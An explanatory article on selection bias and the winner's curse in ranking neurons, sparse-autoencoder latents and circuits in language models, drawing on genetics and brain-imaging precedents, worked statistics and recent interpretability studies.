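The winner's curse inflates the reported effects of the top-ranked neurons. Sampling error also puts the wrong neurons at the top of the ranking. These two problems need different remedies and disappear at different rates.

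In the example with normal effects, a shortlist of the top 100 neurons from 10 positions would contain only one or two of the 100 neurons with the largest true effects. With 100 positions, it would contain about 17. With 1,000 positions, the top neuron's estimated effect would be only 10% too high, but the shortlist would still contain only about 61 of the true top 100.

Most of those 40 neurons fall just outside the true top 100, and the list from 1,000 positions has an average true effect of 0.32, compared with 0.34 for the best possible list. The 1,000-position list is good enough for someone who wants 100 neurons with substantial effects, but a claim that they are the 100 most important neurons would be wrong about more than a third of them.

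Shrinkage corrects only the sizes of the estimates. When all the neurons have the same standard error, it multiplies every observed mean by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Finding a better list takes more positions or better measurements.

### Why correcting for multiple tests is not enough

The winner's curse is easy to confuse with the problem of multiple testing. If a researcher tests 100,000 neurons that have no effect and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, about 5,000 will pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 brain-imaging demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods of the time found parts of its brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional situations, because the analysis did not correct for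 the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues got a similar result with the language model BERT. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 100,000 neurons and an overall rate of 5%, a neuron passes only if its observed mean is at least 4.9 standard errors above zero. This keeps most idle neurons off the list, but it does not correct the estimated effects of the neurons that pass.

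Suppose a neuron has a true effect of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.1. It needs an observed mean of about 0.49 to pass, which it reaches in only 3% of samples. In those samples its observed mean averages 0.53, about 75% too high. The test correctly detects a real effect, but every sample in which the neuron passes overstates that effect by more than half. A neuron with a true effect of 0.8 would pass in nearly every sample, so its estimate would hardly be biased.

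Geneticists see this regularly in genome-wide association studies, which compare many people's DNA at up to millions of places and test each variant for a link with a disease or trait. The usual threshold is a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸, or about 5.45 standard errors from zero. A variant whose true effect is 4 standard errors passes in about 7% of studies, and its estimate in those studies averages 5.9 standard errors, nearly 50% above the true value. *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* says the bias is worst when a study has little power to detect an effect and the threshold is extreme. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* adds that an effect estimated from the same sample used to test it tends to be too high unless the test has 100% power.

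An experiment with simulated brain scans shows how selection can also distort later tests. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate activity in about 100,000 small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) simulated a brain with one active region of 100 voxels, which responded equally to conditions A and B and did not respond to C or D. They located the region by looking for voxels that were more active in A than in D, with a proper correction for multiple tests.

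They then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B. A correct test at the 5% level would find a difference in about 5 of 100 simulations, but theirs found a difference in 20 of 100. The voxels at the edge of the region were selected partly because noise had raised their activity in condition A, and the second comparison included the same noise.

Ablating the top-ranked neurons on the positions used to score them has the same weakness, since positions that happened to inflate a neuron's score will also inflate its measured effect. Switching to a second metric, such as the probability of the right answer instead of the logit gap, doesn't remove the problem either, because the two metrics tend to rise and fall together.

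### Tweedie's formula

The normal shrinkage formula requires an assumption about how true effects are distributed, and the example with ten important neurons shows how badly a wrong assumption can mislead. Tweedie's formula avoids this by using the distribution of the observed means. The statistician Herbert Robbins reported it in 1956, and Bradley Efron examined it as a correction for selection bias in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). It is

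E[μ | x] = x + s² × (d/dx) log f(x),

where s is the standard error and f(x) is the density of observed means across all the neurons, which is roughly the height of a smooth histogram at x.

The second term, the correction, is negative in the right-hand tail because the histogram slopes downward there, so it moves the estimate toward the centre. A steep slope means there are many more neurons just below x than just above it, so a neuron observed at x is more likely to be a weaker neuron with a positive error than a stronger one with a negative error.

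The formula follows from differentiating f. The density f(x) is a sum over all possible true effects μ, where each term is the frequency of μ times the normal density of an error of x − μ. Differentiating with respect to x multiplies each term by −(x − μ)/s². Dividing the result by f(x) gives the average of −(x − μ)/s² among the neurons observed at x, which equals (E[μ | x] − x)/s². Rearranging gives the formula. The derivation doesn't require knowing how the true effects are distributed.

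When the true effects are normally distributed, the formula gives the same result as ordinary shrinkage. With 100 positions in the earlier example, the slope of log f at 0.62 is −0.62/0.02, or −31. Multiplying by s² = 0.01 gives a correction of −0.31, which reduces the estimate from 0.62 to 0.31. If instead ten neurons have a true effect of 1 and the rest have none, the histogram has a large peak at zero and a tiny one near 1. The slope is zero at the top of the tiny peak, so an observed mean of 1.0 needs no correction. An observed mean of 0.3 is on the side of the large peak, and the formula reduces it to almost zero.

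To apply the correction, the researcher has to estimate the slope of the histogram. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a version for genetics that divides the observed values into bins of equal width and fits a smooth curve to the counts. This works well in the middle of the distribution, where each bin holds thousands of neurons. But the correction matters most for the few neurons at the far end, where the bins are nearly empty and the estimated slope depends heavily on the choice of curve.

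The formula also assumes that the errors are normal with a known standard error. If neurons have different standard errors, the researcher can divide each observed mean by its own standard error, apply the formula with s = 1, and multiply the result by that standard error. But the neuron that acts at 2% of positions can only have an observed mean of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on in a sample of ten, so rescaling can't make its error normal. If positions share a template, the calculated standard error is too small, and so is the correction.

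Efron also asks which cases belong in the comparison, a question he calls relevance. If neurons near the output tend to have larger effects than those in early layers, using a single histogram for the whole model will shrink the estimated effects of some late-layer neurons too much and those of some early-layer neurons too little. A separate histogram for each layer would avoid this but leave even fewer neurons in each tail.

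Tweedie's formula cannot improve the list when all the neurons have the same standard error, because a neuron with a higher observed mean never gets a lower corrected estimate. The formula also needs the scores of all the neurons, so a reader who has only a paper's top 20 cannot apply it.

Geneticists also use a correction that doesn't need the histogram, described in *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis*. They draw a random sample of people with replacement, repeat the whole search on that sample, and estimate the winners' effects twice, once from the same sample and once from the people left out of it. The average difference between the two estimates, over many repetitions, shows how much the search inflates the winners' estimated effects. The same procedure would work for neurons, with positions in place of people.

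### Gene selection and brain imaging

Gene researchers ran into the problem when microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, became common. Their data resembled a neuron study's, with thousands of candidates and a few dozen samples. Several studies reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours with almost no errors.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two of the best-known datasets. One had measurements of 2,000 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue, some healthy and some cancerous. The other had measurements of 7,129 genes in 72 samples from patients with one of two types of leukaemia. In one of the earlier studies, the researchers had chosen the genes using all the samples and only then divided the samples into a training set and a test set. The test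 samples had therefore influenced which genes the classifier used, even though it was not trained on them.

When Ambroise and McLachlan estimated the error without accounting for gene selection, a rule with three genes misclassified 6.5% of the colon samples and none of the leukaemia samples. They then repeated the gene selection in each round of testing, leaving out the samples to be classified. The error rose to about 15% for colon tissue and 5% for leukaemia. Both figures are far better than guessing, so the genes did carry information, but the earlier estimates had made the task look much easier than it was.

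They also warned that repeating the selection on slightly different samples usually gives a set that shares only a few genes with the original. The three genes in a published rule may therefore have been chosen largely because of the samples in that study, even if the rule classifies new tumours fairly well.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave a more extreme example from brain imaging. People in a scanner viewed pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used data from every scanning run to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the object's category and the judgment task with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

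The researchers repeated the analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. Separating the training and test runs did not prevent this, because the voxel selection had already favoured voxels whose noise happened to agree across both. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the judgment task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% and remained statistically significant. The original analysis had given high scores to both the real result and the false one, so the scores could not be used to distinguish them.

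Kriegeskorte and colleagues also surveyed all 134 fMRI studies that five leading journals published in 2008. They found that 57 of the studies (42%) had at least one analysis that used the same data for selection and measurement, and they could not tell for another 20. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were false, because the affected analysis was not always central to the paper and they could not tell from the survey how large the distortions were.

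In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) examined correlations that looked too high. In one study of 13 people, brain activity during social rejection had a correlation of 0.88 with how distressed they said they felt. The expected correlation between two imperfect measures is the true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI, the expected correlation would be only about 0.74 even if the underlying relationship were perfect. Many of the 274 correlations they collected from 55 articles were higher than that.

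They asked how the researchers had chosen their voxels, and received answers for 53 of the articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had looked for voxels whose activity correlated with the personality measure, then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. This is very close to ranking neurons by their average effect and reporting the average effect of the top ones.

Other researchers disputed how serious the problem was. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, thought the argument was overstated and amounted to points the field already knew. They also objected that it cast doubt on sound methods for detecting whether an effect exists. Another reply challenged the assumptions behind the ceiling and calculated from Vul and colleagues' own figures that the bias was only about 0.12. A correlation can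 be inflated by that much and still be real, so the dispute was partly about whether a study had claimed to detect an effect or to measure its size.

The same mistake has since appeared in tests of AI agents. Some coding agents can load "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular kinds of task. A benchmark suggested that skills help on most tasks but hurt on some, so it seemed sensible to load them only where the agent did badly without them. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) tested such a rule on records of earlier runs, with at most three runs per condition for each agent-task pair. The rule appeared to raise the success rate by 2 to 3 percentage points.

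Zhang and Long then shuffled the labels showing which runs had used skills, which removed any real effect. The rule still appeared to gain 4 to 7 points. If an agent had happened to succeed in its runs without the skill, the rule selected those runs, and those same successes then counted towards its measured gain. They found no statistically significant gain on runs that were not used to make the choice.

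## How much scores change from one set of positions to another

Researchers can measure how much a ranking depends on its sample by scoring the same model again on different positions and comparing the results. The measurements below cover neurons, sparse-autoencoder latents and the connections between larger components, and a figure for one is only a rough guide to the others.

### Measuring agreement

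The Jaccard index of two lists is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. It is 1 when the order is the same, around 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose a researcher ranks six neurons on two samples.

| Neuron | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
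| Rank on the first sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank on the second sample | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The top three neurons are A, B and C on the first sample and A, B and D on the second. Two neurons are on both lists and four are on at least one, so the Jaccard index is 2/4, or 0.5. To find the rank correlation, the researcher squares each neuron's change in rank and adds the squares, which gives 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 8. The correlation for n neurons is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)). Here n is 6, so the correlation is 1 − 48/210, or 0.77.

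The Jaccard index is lower than the share of neurons that two lists have in common. Two lists of 100 neurons that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. The index can't reach 1 if the lists have different lengths, and the highest possible index for a list of 10 and a list of 28 is 0.36. The rank correlation gives every neuron equal weight, including the thousands with scores near zero, so it can be high even if the top of the ranking changes completely.

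Two lists can have a low Jaccard index even when both consist of neurons with large effects. In the earlier example of 100,000 neurons with normally distributed true effects, two researchers who each used 1,000 separate positions would share only about 46 of their top 100 neurons, an index of 0.30. But the average true effect in each list would be nearly as high as in the best possible list. With 100 positions each, they would share about five neurons, and the average true effect would still be 0.24, compared with 0.34 for the best possible list. Many neurons near the cut-off have almost equal effects, so small errors are enough to change which ones make the list.

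### Neurons behind repetition loops

The Gemma 4 models have a repetition fault in which they write a long list and repeat one entry until they run out of tokens. Lazaridis and colleagues scored the neurons on a run that looped, using activation × gradient with the repeated token's log probability as the metric. They then did the same on six looping runs in each of two models and compared the rankings of all the neurons in one layer.

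| Model | Runs compared | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Same prompt | 0.056 | 0.097 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Different prompts | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Same prompt | 0.122 | 0.205 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Different prompts | 0.138 | 0.198 |

Lists from different runs of the same prompt shared about 10 and 20 neurons out of 100, or about 18 and 34 if the overlap figures are Jaccard indexes. Two random lists would share one neuron or fewer, so the scores did pick up something that recurs, but most of each list changed from run to run.

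Using a different prompt made little further difference, and almost none in 31B. Two runs of the same prompt use different random seeds, so the model writes different text and may get stuck on a different word. The score depends on which word repeats, so the metric itself can change between runs. Some of the disagreement may therefore be real variation in how the model loops rather than error in the scores.

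The choice of layer was unstable too. Lazaridis and colleagues had ablated every layer in turn to help pick one in each model. In all six later runs, the layer with the strongest effect was different from the one they had picked.

They concluded that attribution was useful only for suggesting candidate neurons, and judged the candidates by how often the edited model looped. Removing three neurons from E4B cut the loops from 18 to 2 in 96 held-out runs. As a control, they removed five random sets of three neurons from the same layer, one set at a time. With the model's reasoning mode on, loops remained in 8 to 17% of runs after the random removals, compared with 4% after removing the chosen neurons. With reasoning off, loops remained in 15 to 21% of runs after the random removals and in none after removing the chosen neurons. In 31B with reasoning on, removing 1,062 chosen neurons cut the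 loop rate from 27% to 6%, while removing random sets of the same size left it between 10 and 23%.

So an unstable ranking can still identify neurons with a real effect. The evidence is weaker for new prompts than for new runs, because all the held-out loops came from four prompts. When Lazaridis and colleagues accounted for this by resampling the prompts as well as the runs, the confidence interval for each model included zero.

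Lazaridis and colleagues tested two ways of combining scores from different prompts in 31B, using one prompt that asked for the episodes of *Firefly* and one that asked for those of *The Wire*. Removing only the neurons that ranked highly on both prompts left 9 to 11 loops in 64 runs, compared with 13 in the unedited model. Adding the two scores together and removing the top 1,000 neurons left one loop. The comparison is uneven because the first method removed at most 33 neurons. But the result fits their explanation that different prompts lead to different loops, and that the neurons behind these loops only partly overlap.

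### One latent at many tokens

Researchers often ablate a sparse-autoencoder latent at just one token, usually the one where it is most active, and report the result as the latent's effect. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) tested how much a latent's effect varies, which a measurement at one token leaves out.

Noël trained six sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma-2-2B, starting from the same weights and changing one training choice each time, so that a given latent had roughly the same meaning in all six. Noël then ablated each latent at up to six of the tokens where it was highly active and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Differences between tokens for the same latent accounted for 67.4% of the variance in these effects. The latent, the autoencoder and the interaction between them accounted for the rest.

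These differences were also hard to predict. The token's position in the text, the size of the latent's activation and the activation's rank together explained only 0.5% of them, so a researcher could not correct for the choice of token by adjusting for how active the latent was. If these proportions held for tokens drawn at random, averaging over six tokens would cut the tokens' share of the variance from 67% to about 26%.

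Measuring at the most active token causes a further problem when researchers compare autoencoders, because that token can differ between them. Any two of Noël's six autoencoders had the same most active token for only 13.9% of latents, compared with the 3.5% expected from choosing at random among the tokens where the latent was active. Agreement fell from 18.1% with 96 sequences to 10.0% with 1,536, since a larger collection has more tokens to choose from.

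Noël then measured all six autoencoders at the same tokens. The share of variance that had looked like disagreement about individual latents fell from 7.6% to about zero. In a second model, Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another rule for picking the common tokens. These figures cover only the latents that were active at a common token in all six autoencoders, which were 55% of the latents tested in the first model and 35% in the second.

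A neuron is a fixed part of the model, so its most active token doesn't change with the choice of autoencoder. But the other result probably matters for neurons too. The effect measured at a neuron's most active token may be a poor guide to its average effect. Noël did not test how large the variation is for neurons, or in models outside the Gemma family.

### Circuits on resampled and reworded prompts

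A circuit is a set of components and connections between them that can reproduce a behaviour largely on its own. In the studies below, the components are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and the connections are called edges. Each edge gets a score, so choosing a circuit raises the same sampling problems as choosing neurons.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small by exact patching, one input at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. When they used gradient estimates instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation made the scores less consistent as well as less accurate.

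Variation of this size makes a score from one input unreliable, but averaging over inputs reduces it quickly. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 100 independent inputs give a standard error of 10% of the mean. This is enough to show that a typical edge matters, but not to rank edges with similar effects.

Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling the original inputs with replacement and built a new circuit from each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The index was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

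It is odd that the fresh datasets agreed more than the resamples did. Two fresh datasets should differ by chance at least as much as two resamples of one dataset of the same size, so sampling noise can't explain the result. The averages also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues made no paraphrases for verb agreement. The figures show that circuits change when the data change, but subtracting one figure from another won't separate noise from the effect of wording.

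Analysis settings can matter more than the data. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to complete a date range with a later year than the one in the prompt. One combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10, and the two shared only three edges. But they disagreed with the full model on almost the same share of inputs, 19% and 20%.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The nearly optimal lists of neurons described earlier, with an index of 0.30, would fall far short. This threshold makes sense for a claim that particular components are the mechanism, but it is too strict for a claim that a set of neurons has a strong effect.

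Part of the instability comes from the scoring method, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced this part in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. The method they improved is a form of integrated gradients that moves the input from one prompt to the other in equal steps and weights the gradients at each step equally. But the activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next.

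Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 2.5 in the first step, where the gradient is 1.0, and by 0.5 in the second, where the gradient is 0.2. The standard score multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 3.0 × 0.6, or 1.8. Wu and colleagues use conductance, which multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and adds the results, giving 2.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 2.6. They tested both scores on four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. The circuits chosen by conductance agreed with one another at least as well as those chosen by the standard score.

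Circuits still depended on wording even with better scoring. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit found on one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

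This result is compatible with the index of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. An average over many templates can be stable even if the model doesn't use the resulting circuit for any one of them. A neuron's average score can also hide differences between templates, so researchers who mix templates in the selection set should also look at the scores for each template.

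Wu and colleagues also found that some of the variation between prompts comes from how researchers measure success. A common measure is the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit recovers. For one sentence, the error on this measure was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 with a larger circuit. Extreme values like this usually occurred where the full model's response was close to zero. If a circuit misses by 0.5, the error is 10% when the model's response is 5, and 1,000% when it is 0.05. Neuron effects would have the same problem if a researcher expressed each one as a percentage of the gap at that position. A few positions with tiny gaps could then dominate the average, which researchers can avoid by averaging the raw changes instead.

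### Different circuits with the same effect

Two samples can give different circuits even when the model handles both the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a series of unrelated words, then the beginning of the series again, and has to copy the word that came next the first time. They sorted words into four bands by frequency and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. In each of five Pythia models, they built three circuits per condition from separate datasets, for a total of 75 circuits.

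In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for circuits from the same band. Most of the difference between circuits therefore appeared even when word frequency stayed the same, so the low overlap across bands is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different routes. In the smallest model, the corresponding figures were 0.763 and 0.795.

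Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges found in only one condition helped that condition more than the others. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one, and measured accuracy on every condition. Adding these edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as on their own. Only 1 to 2% of these supposedly specific edges appeared in all three circuits for their condition. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

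Makou and colleagues checked that their procedure could detect a difference, since otherwise finding none would not be convincing. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or giving a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models. In those six, the researchers' procedure found circuits that differed in both their edges and their effects.

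These results make it risky to infer different mechanisms from different circuits, but they don't refute the finding about templates. Wu and colleagues changed sentence structure as well as words, and the loss of overlap between their two groups was far larger than the 0.01 to 0.03 that Makou and colleagues found between frequency bands. Systematically testing each template's circuit on the other templates would show how much of the difference matters.

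Researchers should test a shortlist of neurons on new positions by measuring the neurons' effects as well as checking whether the same neurons are selected again. If two samples give different neurons, the researcher can ablate both sets on a third sample. Similar effects would suggest that the sets are interchangeable. If ablating one set has no effect, its neurons were probably selected because of peculiarities in the original sample.

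### Stable rankings can still be wrong

High agreement between samples doesn't prove that a ranking is good either. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that the most stable methods were among the worst at identifying which parts of a model matter.

They define a neuron as a row of a weight matrix. In a gated MLP, zeroing a row of either input matrix sets one hidden activation to zero, which is the same as ablating a neuron in the usual sense. But they also included rows of the attention matrices and of the MLP's output projection, so their results cover a wider set of components.

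They scored every row of Llama 3.1 8B on 8 short texts, then on 128 texts that included those 8, and compared the two sets of scores to measure stability. They tested whether the scores were right by removing the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important and measuring the model's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. If a ranking is good, removing those rows should not raise perplexity too much.

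| Method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 texts | Jaccard index, 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda (size of weights × size of inputs) | 0.9998 | 0.981 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 0.934 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.756 | 98 |
| Integrated gradients and relevance propagation combined | 0.945 | 0.727 | 66 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 0.635 | 830 |

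The two most stable methods, which rank rows by weight size and by average activation, destroyed the model's performance by removing rows the model needed. Weight size doesn't depend on the text sampled, and average activations are similar on most texts, so both methods produce nearly the same ranking on any sample. Collecting more text would make these rankings more stable but not more accurate.

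Eswar and colleagues also removed the 30% of rows that each method ranked highest, and measured validity as the difference in perplexity between removing the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked rows. Relevance propagation scored best, with a difference of 8.3 million. However, the model is already useless at a perplexity of one million, so the damage from removing the lowest-ranked rows is more informative. That damage was greater for relevance propagation than for integrated gradients.

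In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal would make the instruction-tuned version of the model refuse harmful requests. The unedited model refused 49% of requests involving hate. Removing rows chosen by average activation lowered this to 12%, while removing rows chosen by relevance propagation raised it to 81%. Removing random rows, in the same numbers from the same layers, lowered it to 27%. Eswar and colleagues had picked the settings with the highest refusal rate from a grid of 36, so the 81% is probably a little too high, but this could not account for the 54-point gap between relevance propagation and random rows.

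Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both increased refusals, although they selected mostly different rows. The top 1% of rows from each had a Jaccard index of 0.03 to 0.06, so about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows on one list were also on the other. The model evidently has many sets of rows that can produce the same change in behaviour.

Agreement between samples shows only how much the ranking depends on the particular positions in the sample. Strong agreement suggests that random error is small, but it can't rule out an error that is the same in every sample, such as one caused by a score that measures activity instead of effect, or by a template that all the samples share. Weak agreement is strong evidence against a claim that these exact neurons are the most important ones, but much weaker evidence against a claim that they have an effect.

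### Why a neuron fails on held-out positions

A neuron with a high score can have little effect on held-out positions for several reasons, including selection noise. The table lists the main ones.

| Cause | What the researcher sees | Check that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection noise | The measured effect drops on new positions of the same kind, usually most for the neurons with the highest scores | Repeat the selection with more positions of the same kind. The drop gets smaller |
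| A different kind of position | The effect holds on new positions of the original kind but not on the other kind | Measure each kind separately. More positions of the original kind do not close the gap |
| Approximation error | The attribution score is high, but real ablation does little even on the selection set | Compare the score with real ablation at the same positions |
| Redundant neurons | Ablating one neuron does little because others compensate | Ablate the candidates together. The joint effect is much larger than the sum of the single effects |

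The researcher can rule out approximation error and redundancy first, because those checks need no new data. If actually ablating the neurons has a clear effect on the selection set but little effect on the held-out set, the remaining explanations are noise and that the held-out set contains a different kind of position. To tell which, the researcher needs two held-out samples, one with the original kind of position and one with the new kind.

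Suppose that ablating the shortlisted neurons lowers the logit gap by 0.60 on the 50 positions used to select them, by 0.35 on 500 new positions from the same templates, and by 0.05 on 500 positions from other templates. The decline from 0.60 to 0.35 is mostly due to selection noise, and the decline from 0.35 to 0.05 comes from the change of template. Selecting the neurons on 500 positions instead of 50 would shrink the first decline, but there is no reason to expect it to remove the second.

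This comparison works only if the researcher has defined what counts as the same kind of position. Suppose a neuron acts only on irregular nouns, and the selection set contains more of them than the held-out set. If both sets are random samples of all nouns, the difference in the neuron's scores is noise. If the selection set came from a list of difficult nouns and the held-out set from ordinary text, the difference is a shift, and a larger sample from the same list would reproduce it.

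Lazaridis and colleagues reversed the sign of one neuron's output in Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of the four Gemma models they tested. This removed all 13 loops in the 128 runs they had used to choose the edit. In 96 held-out runs, it reduced the loops only from 6 to 4, stopping five and starting three new ones. The held-out runs had both new random seeds and new prompts, so either could be responsible for the weaker result. Running the original prompts with new seeds would have shown how much of the loss came from the seeds alone.

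## Splitting the positions and freezing the candidate set

The Gemma 4 E2B test mixed up new seeds and new prompts. A researcher can avoid this by deciding which positions the claim covers before scoring any neurons, then dividing those positions so that the selection and held-out sets differ only by chance. Positions of another kind can go in a third set, with their results reported separately.

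### Define the positions first

The definition should specify where the positions come from, for example "the last token before the verb, in sentences built from these 20 templates and 60 nouns". It also needs an eligibility rule for which of these positions count. Most studies need such a rule because ablation reveals little about verb agreement in sentences where the intact model picks the wrong verb.

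The rule for selecting positions can use the text and the intact model's predictions, but not attribution scores or ablation results. A researcher might remove the held-out positions where ablation failed to weaken the behaviour, reasoning that the model must use a different mechanism there. The remaining positions would then show an effect even if the average over all positions were zero.

Erramilli (2026) had to change the eligibility rule in *ObserverBench*, a benchmark for methods that predict the effects of interventions, after a failed start. In one task, the prompt lists three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeats "B". The model, Qwen2.5-7B, should continue with "blue". The plan required the model to rank the right word above the other two on at least 95% of prompts. It did so on 92.97%, so Erramilli stopped the run before looking at any attention or intervention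 results.

The second version kept the 95% requirement but included only prompts where the model ranked the right word first and gave it at least four times the average probability of the other two. Erramilli assigned 3,072 new prompts to separate banks before scoring them, and 2,612 passed. He used each bank for one purpose, such as choosing attention heads (the units that make up an attention block), confirming the choice, or running the final test.

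The model gets every eligible prompt right, so the 95% requirement can no longer fail. The change was still fair, because no intervention result had influenced it, but it narrowed the claim. On unfiltered prompts, the right word was the model's top prediction from its whole vocabulary only 24% of the time.

With the prompts settled, Erramilli ranked all 784 heads by their attention to the right word, ablated the top 32 on a second bank of prompts, and kept eight. Erramilli chose the eight by the lower end of each head's confidence interval rather than by the estimate itself, which penalises heads with noisy effects. On 256 prompts from a third bank, ablating the eight heads lowered the right word's margin by 3.45, compared with 0.17 for matched controls.

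### Split by document, template or name

Positions from the same document share a topic and a vocabulary, so a neuron with an unusually large effect at one of them often has a large effect at the others. The correlation between two positions in the same document, ρ, measures how strong this tendency is. If each document supplies m positions, the variance of the sum of a neuron's effects in that document is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the document's average:

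(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in square brackets, called the design effect, is the factor by which the correlation multiplies the variance. With 40 documents, five positions in each and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3. Dividing 200 by 3 shows that the 200 positions carry as much information as about 67 independent ones, and the true standard error is 1.7 times what the formula σ/√n gives.

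Taking more positions from the same documents hardly helps. Fifty from each of the 40 documents would give 2,000 positions, equivalent to about 78 independent ones, and taking even more could not raise that above 80. Taking one position from each of 200 documents would give 200 independent positions.

Splitting by token causes a more serious problem, because each document then contributes to both sets. Suppose each of the 40 documents has ten positions, and the researcher uses five for selection and five for testing. With σ = 1, the selection error has a variance of 0.5/40 + 0.5/200 = 0.015. The first term, 0.0125, comes from the choice of documents, so the held-out set shares that part of the error. On average, 0.0125/0.015, or five-sixths, of the inflation in the top neuron's score carries over to the held-out result.

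If none of 100,000 neurons has a true effect, the top one will have an observed mean of about 0.54 on the selection set. It will average 0.45 on the held-out tokens, which looks like a successful replication, but zero on new documents.

Near-copies of a prompt should also stay on the same side of the split. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a model's activations on small maze-like puzzles contain information about a path the model did not choose. Each puzzle came in 16 versions, with changes such as new labels or reordered rules. Sion kept all 16 versions together and generated a separate test set of 300 puzzle families that shared no labels or prompts with the development data.

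When prompts are built from templates, the researcher may need to split both the templates and the names that fill them between the selection and held-out sets. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did this in *Copying Before Suppression*, which studies prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name, John, to the correct one, Mary. Dahiya and Blondin looked for attention heads responsible for this error.

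They replaced each head's output on a first set of prompts and kept the heads whose replacement helped the correct name on two measures. They ranked these heads on a second set and froze the list. Then they divided the remaining names and templates into two non-overlapping groups, using one to calculate replacement values and the other to measure the effect of replacing all the frozen heads at once. In the official model with 160 million parameters, this raised the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's by 0.80. In two larger models, the gains were 0.29 and 0.38.

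The frozen lists contain as many heads as passed the first screen (21 of 144 in the 160-million-parameter model), so the ranking apparently removed none. The screen tested only the direction of each effect, so a head that does nothing can pass by chance. The held-out result is therefore good evidence about the set as a whole but weak evidence about any one head. The evaluation prompts also came from only three or four groups of templates, so they test new names much more thoroughly than new sentence structures.

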